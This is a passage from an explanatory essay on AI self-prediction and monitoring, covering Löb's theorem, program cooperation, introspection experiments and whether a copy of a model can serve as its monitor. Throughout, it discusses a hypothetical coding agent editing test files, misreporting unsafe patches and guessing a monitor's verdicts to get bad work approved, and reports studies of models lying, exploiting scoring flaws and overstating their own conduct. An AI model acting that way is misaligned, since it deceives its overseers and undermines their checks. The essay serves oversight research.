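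The algorithm does better on less paradoxical questions about itself. If its prices for a series of sentences lie between 60 and 70 cents, it eventually becomes almost certain that they do, except when they are within a shrinking margin of either limit. It also learns not to expect its beliefs to change in any particular direction. If it expected tomorrow's price to be higher, traders could profit by buying today, so today's price must already match the expected one.

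Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a form of self-trust. On the supposition that it will later give a sentence a probability above 95 per cent, a logical inductor gives it a probability of at least about 95 per cent now. The theorem would be false with a perfectly sharp threshold, because of sentences like "My later probability for this sentence will be below one half." If the later probability is exactly one half, the sentence is false, and on that supposition the inductor gives it a probability near 0. If the later probability is only known to be very close to one half, the sentence could be either true or false, and the inductor gives it a probability of about one half.

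The algorithm can also form sensible expectations about whether programs will halt, which no general method can decide for every program. Given a series of programs that never halt, it learns not to expect them to halt within any computable time limit, even if no proof exists that they run forever.

These guarantees hold only in the limit, or with poor bounds on how soon they take effect. They apply to long series of sentences that a fast program can write out, not to any particular sentence at a particular time. Garrabrant and colleagues themselves call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". A developer who asked such a reasoner about the coding agent's next patch could not know whether it had run long enough to be trusted.

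### Löb's theorem and self-trust

An agent that requires proof has more trouble trusting itself. Let S be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let □φ be the statement "S proves φ". By Löb's theorem, if S proves □φ → φ, then S proves φ.

The statement □φ → φ means that S is reliable about φ, in the sense that if S proves φ, then φ is true. The theorem implies that S can prove its own reliability only about statements that it can prove anyway. If φ is "0 = 1", then □φ → φ amounts to the claim that S contains no proof of 0 = 1, which means that S is consistent. A consistent S cannot prove 0 = 1, so it cannot prove its own consistency either, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

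The proof of Löb's theorem uses the same kind of self-reference that lets a program obtain its own source code. Assume that S proves □φ → φ.

1. There is a sentence ψ that S proves equivalent to "if S proves ψ, then φ", or □ψ → φ.
2. Suppose S proves ψ. Then S proves □ψ → φ. It also proves □ψ, because checking a proof is a mechanical task that S can describe. So S proves φ. S can carry out this whole piece of reasoning itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
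3. Combining this with the assumption, S proves □ψ → φ. But that is equivalent to ψ, so S proves ψ.
4. Since S proves ψ, it proves □ψ, and step 3 then gives φ.

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described what this means for an agent that builds a successor or modifies itself. Suppose the agent acts only when S proves that the action is safe, and it hands over its work to a successor that follows the same rule with the same S. The successor will take an action b only if S proves that b is safe. To conclude from this that b is safe, the agent needs the statement "if S proves that b is safe, then b is safe" for every b the successor might choose. By Löb's theorem, S proves this statement only for actions that S already proves safe. If S proved the statement for every action, S would also prove every action safe, including disastrous ones. The agent therefore has to check the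 successor's possible actions one at a time, which defeats the purpose of handing over the work.

An agent can avoid the obstacle by using a stronger formal system than its successor uses and proving that the successor's system is reliable. But the successor would then need a still weaker system for its own successor, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) takes up Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's requirement that an agent should be able to trust another by reasoning about its general properties, without predicting what it will do. The paper also cites Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Logical inductors, for example, treat a claim as likely to be true to about the degree that they will come to believe it, but never assume that whatever they come to believe is true.

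Removing the obstacle doesn't by itself establish trust. Demski and colleagues study agents that choose whatever response they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they were in. If such an agent selects its entire plan in one calculation, and its rewards depend only on its outward behaviour, it has no reason to modify itself, because any plan that includes self-modification has an equally good counterpart without it. But this agent has already decided everything, so it hardly needs to trust a later self.

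Agents that choose one action at a time can fail to coordinate with themselves. In one of the paper's examples, an agent chooses between a red button and a green one. It then loses its memory of the choice, learns that it has chosen once before, and chooses again. It receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that its other self presses red, red is worth $3.50 to it and green only $3, so it presses red. If its other self reasons in the same way, the prediction fulfils itself, as a forecast of a bank run can, and they get $5 instead of $10. To prove that such agents won't want to modify themselves, Demski and colleagues first assume that the agent never faces traps like this, but they call that assumption "bold and unjustifiable". They then try more realistic assumptions, but describe all their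 results as mathematical sketches.

### Programs that cooperate by reading each other's source code

Löb's theorem can also make prediction succeed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's source code before choosing. A program that cooperated only with exact copies of itself would defect if the other program's code differed trivially. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but two programs that did this would simulate each other forever.

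*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which looks for a proof in ordinary arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if there is such a proof and defects otherwise. As long as arithmetic proves only truths, no opponent can defect against a FairBot that cooperates.

When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, but Löb's theorem shows that they cooperate. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second does. S proves □A → B from the source code, because the second FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the first does. Likewise, S proves □B → A. A proof of "A and B" would yield a proof of each, so S proves that if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true. By Löb's theorem, S proves "A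 and B". Both programs find the proof and cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result. The two programs needn't be copies, and can use different programming languages and even different formal systems, as long as the systems share enough of the reasoning.

Each FairBot therefore predicts the other with certainty while the other is predicting it. This doesn't contradict the diagonal argument, because each uses its prediction to match the other's choice and neither has to predict every opponent. Suppose FairBot plays a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. To prove that this program cooperates, FairBot would have to prove that there is no proof of its own cooperation. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so proving that any statement has no proof would amount to proving arithmetic consistent from within arithmetic, which is impossible.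 FairBot finds no proof and defects, and the other program also finds no proof and so cooperates. FairBot makes no false prediction, but it fails to predict that the other program will cooperate.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, although it could safely defect against them. A refinement called PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It searches for the second proof in a slightly stronger system that assumes arithmetic is consistent. It needs this assumption when it faces FairBot, because FairBot defects against such a program only after finding no proof that the program will cooperate, and PrudentBot can't prove that no such proof exists without the assumption. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against programs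 that always cooperate.

A real program can't search infinitely many proofs. Barasz and colleagues note that a FairBot that checks only proofs up to a fixed length still cooperates with its counterpart if the limit is high enough. Andrew Critch developed a bounded form of Löb's theorem for such agents in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). The search is very inefficient, and it succeeds because FairBot's code is a few lines long and its one decision depends on a simple statement about proofs. A copy of the coding agent might have access to all of the agent's weights, but nobody has a practical way to turn hundreds of billions of weights into a proof of what the agent will do with the test files.

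## Whether a model knows its own behaviour better than an outsider does

When a developer asks the coding agent whether it will edit the test files, the agent simply answers, whereas FairBot looks for a proof about its opponent's code. The agent's answer may well be right, but it needn't come from any special knowledge the agent has of itself. If another model that had read the same logs would answer equally well, the developer would gain nothing by asking the agent itself.

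According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge*, most philosophers accept that each person has some way of knowing their own mental states that nobody else can use. You can tell you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, while other people have to infer it from what you do and say. For a model, privileged access means information about itself that an outsider with the same behavioural data lacks. A model has a special advantage in monitoring itself only if it has such information and its answers reflect it. Researchers have looked for privileged access in models' predictions of single answers, accounts of their own tendencies, explanations of what they did, and reports of their internal states.

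### Single answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues introduced the standard test in *Looking Inward* (2024). They gave a model many prompts and recorded simple properties of its answers, such as the second character. They then trained the model to predict these properties from only a hypothetical question ("Suppose you were asked the following"). They trained a second model on the same records of the first model's answers, and had both models predict the same properties of the first model's answers to new prompts. If the first model predicts more accurately despite the shared training data, this suggests that it has information the records don't contain.

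| Trained predictor | Accuracy about Llama 70B | Accuracy about GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did. If one model were simply better at prediction, it would have predicted both models better. Binder and colleagues also trained a model further to change its behaviour after it had learned to predict itself, and its predictions changed to match.

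The advantage was limited to simple tasks. The model correctly predicted whether a user's stated opinion would sway its answer 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 76.5 per cent for the outsider. Models also did badly at predicting properties of long outputs. One of the researchers notes in the online discussion *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection* that it is easy to find tasks on which models have no advantage in predicting themselves, and agrees that the successes may come from "self-simulation", in which the model begins to compute the answer it would give, then reports only a property of that answer.

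Self-simulation would explain the failure on long outputs. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. The second character of an answer usually depends on only the first token or two, but the ending of a story depends on hundreds. To predict the ending from a short question, the model would have to do the same work as writing the story, but in far fewer steps. Lloyd's argument that simulating yourself is less efficient than being yourself applies here, unless the story can be predicted by some shortcut.

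Song, Mahowald and Hu object in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) that a model may predict itself well only because it predicts similar models well. Suppose a model always predicts that every model, including itself, will answer as it would. It will be right about itself every time, right 95 per cent of the time about a sibling that agrees with it on 95 per cent of prompts, and often wrong about an unrelated model. GPT-4o and Llama 70B are unrelated, so the gap in accuracy between them might reflect how different they are.

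Song and colleagues tested 21 open models, with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, to separate self-knowledge from similarity. Some were siblings that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. The researchers took pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical and measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure was the difference between the log probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences. The other was the model's answer to a question such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match a sibling's.

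On the 294 sentence pairs where the models disagreed, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. A model's answers matched the probabilities of closely related models about as well as its own. After accounting for similarity between models, a model's answers matched its own probabilities slightly less well than expected. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, gave the same result for encyclopedia articles, news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words.

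These findings don't contradict the earlier ones. Song and colleagues didn't train any model to predict itself, and they measured sentence probabilities instead of answers to questions. They acknowledge that training, or larger models, might give a different result. But their objection also applies to the original test. Llama 70B predicted its own short answers better than GPT-4o did after learning from the same records, but a sibling of Llama 70B might have predicted them equally well. Repeating the test with a sibling as the outsider would settle this. That comparison would also be more useful to a developer, who often has an earlier version of the agent available.

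### Behavioural tendencies

A developer usually cares more about how often an agent does something, such as editing the test files after two failures, than about the second character of an answer. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can accurately estimate how often they do such things. They used nine evaluations, covering behaviour such as lying under pressure, misusing tools and exploiting flaws in a task's scoring. They tested twelve model configurations from six laboratories, including three leading models that were each run with and without step-by-step reasoning.

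Each evaluation has many conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, each condition is an exam subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. Blandfort and Pawar correlated the predicted rates with the measured ones across conditions. A correlation of 1 means the predictions follow the differences between conditions perfectly, and 0 means they carry no information about those differences.

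| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about itself, shown its record on other conditions | 0.19 |
| An outside model shown the same record | 0.28 |
| The model about itself, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model about "capable AI agents in general", shown the exact questions | 0.28 |
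| Other models about themselves, shown the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. When a model was shown the test questions, its predictions correlated with its own behaviour at 0.27 and with other models' behaviour at 0.25. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give in to a user's objection on any subject, and predicted the same of AI assistants in general. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from written descriptions, but little knowledge of what sets each of them apart.

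A model can't show self-knowledge if all models behave alike, so Blandfort and Pawar also estimated how much of a model's behaviour was peculiar to it. Let r be the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average of the others, and c the highest correlation that noise in the measurements would allow. The share of reliable variation peculiar to the model is 1 − (r/c)². For example, if r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is about 56 per cent. The estimated share was only about 4 per cent for the difficulty of exam subjects, but reached about 97 per cent in tests of whether agents follow a company's policies. A lack of differences between models therefore doesn't explain the failure to show self-knowledge. On the long agentic tasks, though, the models saw only the opening situation, and anyone might find it hard to forecast what followed.

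After adjusting for other models' behaviour, a model's predictions from the exact questions still had a small correlation, 0.12, with its own behaviour. This might reflect self-knowledge, but it might also come from a better reading of the questions. The leading models were not detectably better than the smaller ones at reporting their own tendencies, although the estimates are uncertain enough that they could be modestly better.

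Putting the question in the second person clearly made models' answers more flattering to themselves. When a high rate would be harmful, they gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On exam questions, where a high score is good, they gave themselves higher scores. An agent's assurance that it wouldn't edit the test files is therefore weak evidence. Asking it the same question about agents in general would be at least as informative, and the answer would be less flattering.

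Blandfort and Pawar then trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to predict the recorded behaviour, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before training. The improvement also did not extend to other behaviours. Training on single prompts helped models predict their responses to single prompts, as in the work of Binder and colleagues, but did not help them predict their tendencies.

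These results are consistent if the two kinds of self-prediction draw on different information. A model may compute much of a short answer while answering a question about that answer. But one such computation doesn't contain a rate across hundreds of situations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that training can only add the rate as a separate fact, which goes out of date when the behaviour changes.

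Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found a partial exception. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters, such as Gregor Samsa picking a washing machine. Each character had random weights on five attributes, such as noise and price. The training data included the right choice between two products but not the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model to state the weights.

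Early in training, the model chose well but described its preferences poorly. The weights it stated correlated only 0.25 with those its choices implied. Later the correlation rose to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe its preferences. The model couldn't have guessed the weights from common sense, because they were random. The same parts of the network became important for both choosing and describing. On a scale where 1 means an identical pattern of importance, the average overlap was 0.34 in 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 in 32 otherwise similar models with inaccurate ones.

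This is good evidence that a model can report a tendency by drawing on some of the mechanisms that produce it, but not that it has an advantage over outsiders. The researchers recovered the weights from the model's choices with a standard statistical method, and an outsider who saw the same choices could do the same. The result also covered only a narrow task, and smaller models in the same family didn't develop accurate reports under ordinary training.

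### Explanations and causes

Models may be better at explaining a decision than at predicting a rate. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) judged explanations by whether they help someone else predict the model's behaviour. In one task, a model decided from a short description whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its decision. The researchers then picked another patient from the same dataset who differed from the first in at most two features. Five other models guessed what the first model would decide about this patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

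The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent, it gives 25 per cent of the possible improvement (0.05/0.20). Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases on health, business and ethics, explanations gave 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign of privileged access.

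That comparison is less strict than the standard test. The other models matched the target on one answer, but two models can reach the same answer for different reasons, so one model's explanation may not fit the other. An outsider that had studied a long record of the target's decisions might have worked out its reasons. The result therefore shows that a model's explanation contains information specific to that model, but not that a well-informed outsider couldn't obtain it.

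Between about 6 and 15 per cent of the explanations were also seriously wrong, leading all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was avoiding active measures. When the researchers exchanged the men and the women, it swerved into the men.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, applied the strict test to the causes of behaviour. They looked for odd behaviour in realistic conversations and edited the prompts to find out what caused it. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters to a and b. The original names had apparently suggested a range that the code didn't produce. Each experiment yields a yes-or-no question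 about whether a particular edit would change the behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer such questions. Each was trained on 23,944 examples about itself and, in a separate run, on the same number about the other model. On well over a thousand new questions about each model, the other model did as well as the model itself. All four trained predictors came close to or matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversation. The effects of the edits were therefore fairly predictable, but neither model had an advantage in predicting the effects on itself.

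Changes in behaviour during training don't seem to explain the lack of an advantage. In another run, the researchers penalised Qwen3-8B for any change in its ordinary behaviour. Its behaviour stayed almost the same, which largely removes the difficulty Blandfort and Pawar encountered, but its predictions got no better.

Karvonen and colleagues also found that untrained models' explanations of their odd behaviour did not help other models predict it. A difference in tasks may explain why this seems to conflict with Mayne and colleagues' result. A model that classifies patients by age and blood pressure can state a rule that applies to the next patient, while a model that misreads a function because of its parameter names has made a mistake and may have no rule to state.

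The disagreement about trained self-prediction is harder to resolve. Belinda Li and colleagues used the same two models as Karvonen and colleagues. They trained the models to predict whether removing a planted hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)", would change their answers. Each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. Binder and colleagues, using different models, had found no such advantage on a very similar question about a user's stated opinion.

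Karvonen and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The effect may be fragile and depend on details of the models and the task. Or a model may have to learn how the target generally behaves before it can benefit from inside information. It can learn this quickly when every question is about a hint, but a wider range of questions might need more training than the models received. The second explanation can be tested, because it predicts that the gap between the model and the outsider should grow with more training data. Until someone finds such a gap, developers have no good reason to expect a model to have an advantage over an outsider on varied, realistic questions.

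### Internal states

The clearest evidence for privileged access comes from experiments that alter a model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a model's activations on a prompt asking about a word such as "dust" and subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern that represents the concept. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its network, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything.

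At the best injection strength and location, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text. Without an injection, none of the publicly available models reported one in 100 trials. Injections also did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to unrelated questions. An outsider who saw only the prompt could not have detected the injection.

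In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense. When asked about the word, the model called it an accident. But when Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the activations from before the reply, the model tended to accept the word as intended. It seems to have used its earlier activations to judge whether the word was its own. The experiment also shows that someone who can alter a model's activations can change what it says about its intentions.

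In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection test on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best location, Qwen3-235B detected 54 per cent of the injections and Llama 3.1 405B detected 32 per cent, again with no false alarms in a few dozen trials. But neither named the right concept in more than 14 per cent of trials at any location. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it was "apple" three times out of four. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is.

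With some injections, the models were as likely to report a thought in another model as in themselves, which suggests that the injections made them more likely to answer "yes" in general. At a setting without this problem, Qwen still said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injected thoughts more often than either of these, so some of the detection is real.

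Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a condition in which the prompt, rather than an edit to its activations, pushes the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported these cases as injections, even after the researchers had explained the difference. So the models may be sensitive to any unusual state, whatever its cause. The researchers couldn't test Claude this way because outsiders can't access its activations.

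The dispute here is mostly about interpretation. Singh and colleagues accept that the injection test requires privileged access, but they deny that passing it demonstrates introspection in a strong sense. That would require the model to represent its own states as states, and a simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations were unusually large would also pass. Lindsey likewise says that the evidence for such representations is only indirect. For monitoring, reliability matters more than this distinction. A crude detector would be useful if it worked, but this one misses most injections and appears to confuse them with odd prompts.

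The criticism is more serious for a second kind of experiment, in which researchers sort inputs by a model's activations and ask the model to predict the categories from examples. In one version, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues used a model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France and gave it a text that says the capital is Rome. The categories reflect how strongly the network represents each belief. Models chose the correct one of three categories 42 to 54 per cent of the time. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier given only the words "France" and "Rome", represented as they enter the network, and it was correct 50 to 57 per cent of the time. The classifier had up to 450 examples to learn from and the models only 30, so its higher accuracy doesn't necessarily make it the better learner. But its success means that the categories can be predicted from the inputs alone,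 so a model could pass the test without any access to its own activations.

Models' reports of their own settings have a similar weakness. Comsa and Shanahan reported that a model could tell its sampling temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes a later study in which models generally reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting. Another model could judge the temperature equally well from the text. Aoki and colleagues tested whether models can control their activations when the text gives no clue. Four open models showed no reliable control when they had to repeat a fixed sentence for 50 turns with only a score computed from their activations as feedback.

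Information inside a network may also help little in predicting behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools for reading another model's activations, then asked it whether edits to a prompt would change that model's behaviour. The probability that Claude would rate a randomly chosen true claim above a false one was 0.814 without any tool and between 0.808 and 0.812 with one. Similar tools have helped uncover quirks that researchers deliberately trained into models, but in these more natural cases, the tools almost never revealed what had caused the behaviour.

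### The theorems, and what a useful advantage would look like

None of these experiments tests the impossibility theorems. The theorems rule out predictors that are guaranteed to be right in every case, while the experiments measure how often a predictor is right on a sample of ordinary questions. A model that predicted itself correctly on a million test prompts would not refute the theorems, because the prompts might not include a case where the model does the opposite of what was predicted. A correlation of 0.04 does not confirm them either, because the models failed on questions about exam subjects and company policies, and nobody gave them the forecasts to contradict.

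The demon theorems also apply to outsiders, since every predictor inside the world fails somewhere. A model has privileged access if it predicts its own behaviour better than an outsider does. Because the theorems limit both predictors, we can't use them to tell which is better at forecasting whether the model will edit test files.

Researchers would need a stricter experiment than any so far to show that an agent has a useful advantage in predicting itself. The outsider should have access to the same behavioural record as the agent, and should be a closely related model of similar ability, so that neither similarity nor skill explains the result. The agent should make its forecast in one conversation and act in another. The behaviour should also be hard for the developer to discover by running the agent, because repeated trials are usually a better guide than a forecast. Rare, expensive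 or irreversible acts would qualify, as would faults that appear only at the end of long tasks.

Suppose that 20 of the agent's next 1,000 patches will be unsafe, and the developer has time to inspect 50. If an outsider's forecasts lead the developer to 12 of the unsafe patches, and adding the agent's own forecasts raises this to 16 with the same number of inspections, then the agent's forecasts are useful. The gain would have to persist despite the flattering bias that Blandfort and Pawar measured and any leniency towards the agent's own work. It would also have to hold for the patches that the agent has most reason to misreport, where it may know that a patch is unsafe but not say so.

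## Whether a copy of a model can monitor it

A developer can have a copy of the coding agent check the agent's next patch once it is written, instead of asking the agent to forecast it. The copy has the same weights, so it might understand the agent's work better than any other monitor could, but it might also overlook everything the agent overlooked.

### What the theorems imply for copies

A copy can predict the agent perfectly if the developer removes all randomness and gives the copy exactly the same input, including the contents of each file the agent opens and the result of each test it runs. The copy will then write the same patch, and the developer can read it before the agent touches any real files. But this takes as much computation as the task itself, and someone still has to decide whether the patch is safe.

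A copy of a model instructed to monitor an agent can judge the agent's work differently than the agent does, even with identical weights, because the two receive different inputs. For example, the agent receives a request to fix a bug, while the copy receives the finished patch and a question about whether it is safe. The copy is useful as a monitor only if it sometimes rejects work the agent was willing to submit.

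In Wolpert's theory, two copies of a model are distinguishable if a developer can prompt them independently, although no device is distinguishable from itself. By the second demon theorem, at most one of the two copies can be guaranteed to be right about the other.

If the copies had the same options and the same ways of finding out about each other, neither could be guaranteed to be right about the other, because any method that worked for one would also work for the other. Monitoring breaks this symmetry because the copy reads the patch after the agent has written it, while the agent writes without seeing the verdict. The theorem therefore allows the copy to be right about the agent every time, provided the agent is not guaranteed to foresee the copy's verdicts. An agent that wanted approval for a bad patch could still often guess the verdict correctly, because the theorem rules out only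 a guarantee.

Whether a copy is a good monitor depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the agent, which the theorems don't cover.

### The case for and against using a copy

A smaller monitor may not understand a patch that the agent wrote. A copy has the same ability as the agent, so it should understand the patch given enough time. It is also available as soon as the agent is, and the developer doesn't have to train a second model or send private code to another company.

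A copy also shares the agent's concepts, so it might be able to interpret internal states that an outsider could not. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tests a method that relies on these shared concepts. The method fine-tunes two copies of the monitored model, one to turn an activation into a short English explanation and the other to rebuild the activation from that explanation.

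Monitors that read the explanations were fairly good at identifying which conversation the model had been processing, but much worse at picking out a true account of the conversation from fluent alternatives with one or two details changed. On the second task, a language model reading the explanations closed only 12 per cent of the gap between an uninformed score and a perfect one for Qwen2.5-7B, and about 25 per cent for Gemma-3-12B. It closed 92 to 100 per cent when it read the transcript instead. The explanations also never mentioned a hint that had swayed the monitored model's answer, although a simple classifier could detect the hint's influence in the activations. Training rewarded explanations for helping to rebuild the activation, not for ruling out false accounts, so a different method might make better use of the shared concepts. For now, the patch and the transcript give a copy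 much better evidence.

The argument against using a copy as a monitor is that it may share the agent's blind spots. Suppose the agent writes 10 bad patches. A monitor that misses 10 per cent of bad patches lets 1 through, but if shared flaws raise the miss rate to 80 per cent, it lets 8 through. The developer might not expect this, because the same copy could catch 90 per cent of the bad patches in a test set of other programmers' mistakes. Those mistakes aren't representative of the agent's own, many of which exist because the model didn't notice what was wrong while writing the patch.

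Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use an exact formula for this overlap. Two models judge the same set of false claims. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of these claims that each model wrongly accepts, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between their errors. The share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected if the errors were independent. With error rates of 10 and 5 per cent, independent errors overlap on 0.5 per cent of the claims. If the weaker model makes every error the better one makes, the errors overlap on 5 per cent. The number of shared errors can therefore vary tenfold without any change in either model's accuracy.

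If both models wrongly accept 10 per cent of false claims, the second misses a fraction 0.1 + 0.9ρ of the first one's errors, where ρ is the correlation between the two models' errors. With no correlation, 1 bad patch in 10 gets through, as in the example. For 8 in 10 to get through, the correlation would have to be about 0.78.

### How far models' errors overlap

Raw agreement between models is a poor measure of shared flaws. Two models that each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly, with independent errors, will both be right on 81 per cent of them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance and divide by the most that could remain:

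(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The result is 0 for models that agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. Two different wrong answers to a question count as a disagreement. Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes.

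*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a simpler measure. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Agreement was more common between models from the same company, and between accurate models even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a figure of 87 per cent on legal questions.

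Some of this trend may come from the questions, since the ones that better models still get wrong may more often have a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. But Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend.

Some figures overstate how much models share the same flaws. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. It defines error as the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so if two ideal forecasters both give an event a 70 per cent chance and it doesn't happen, their errors are identical even though neither made a mistake. A high correlation on this measure can therefore come from shared good judgement as well as shared flaws.

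These studies compare different models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) also compares repeated answers from the same model, which is closer to the case of copies. The models made rough numerical estimates. Repeated answers to a question varied independently around the model's average answer, with correlations between −0.010 and 0.032. But the average was wrong, so asking more copies cancels out the random variation and leaves the error they all share. Switching to another model helped only partly, because the average errors of different models had a correlation of about 0.65 even when extreme questions counted for less.

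This suggests that a copy can catch errors the agent wouldn't repeat on a second attempt, but may miss errors that come from lasting misconceptions. However, checking a patch is a different task from writing one, and a model may recognise an error in finished code that it would make again if it wrote the code from scratch.

Choosing a monitor from another model family reduces the correlation between the two models' errors, but the benefit can be small. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families. When they used a simple classifier to read each model's verdicts from its activations, the correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. The share of false claims that both models accepted hardly differed, at 9.8 per cent within families and 8.9 per cent across them. With another type of classifier, the share was slightly higher across families (8.9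 per cent) than within them (8.4 per cent).

The formula explains why. Suppose again that each model accepts 10 per cent of false claims. A monitor with a correlation of 0.36 would miss about 4 of the agent's 10 bad patches, and one with a correlation of 0.26 would miss about 3. A monitor from the same family with half the error rate would also miss about 3, so a monitor's accuracy can matter as much as its family. These figures are all well below 8, but a copy resembles the agent more closely than other models in its family do. Gorbett and colleagues also warn that errors may overlap more when one model judges another's work than when both judge claims from a fixed list.

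A developer might instead use several monitors and take a vote. If n monitors have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. This number can't exceed 1/ρ, however many monitors the developer adds.

| Study | Monitors | Equivalent number of independent monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 | 3.5 |
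| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 2.6 |

The first row comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested leading models as judges, and the second from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026). The third comes from *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling in which errors had a correlation of 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.34 between models from different families. At a correlation of 0.53, even an unlimited number of judges from one family would be worth fewer than two independent judges. Using a different type of model may not help either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models share errors even with models built specifically for judging.

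Voting improves accuracy only in some cases. The panel in *SynthAVE* did better than any of its members, but the best single judge clearly beat the panel on two of Kohli's three datasets. In the study of Colombian law, a vote among 15 models was right 84 per cent of the time and the best model 90 per cent, although for 98 per cent of the questions at least one model had the right answer. Another monitor can be useful without making the panel measurably more independent. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) replaced one of seven judges with a separate verification signal. The equivalent number of independent judges didn't detectably change, but the panel became more accurate, and all of the improvement came from cases where the vote was close.

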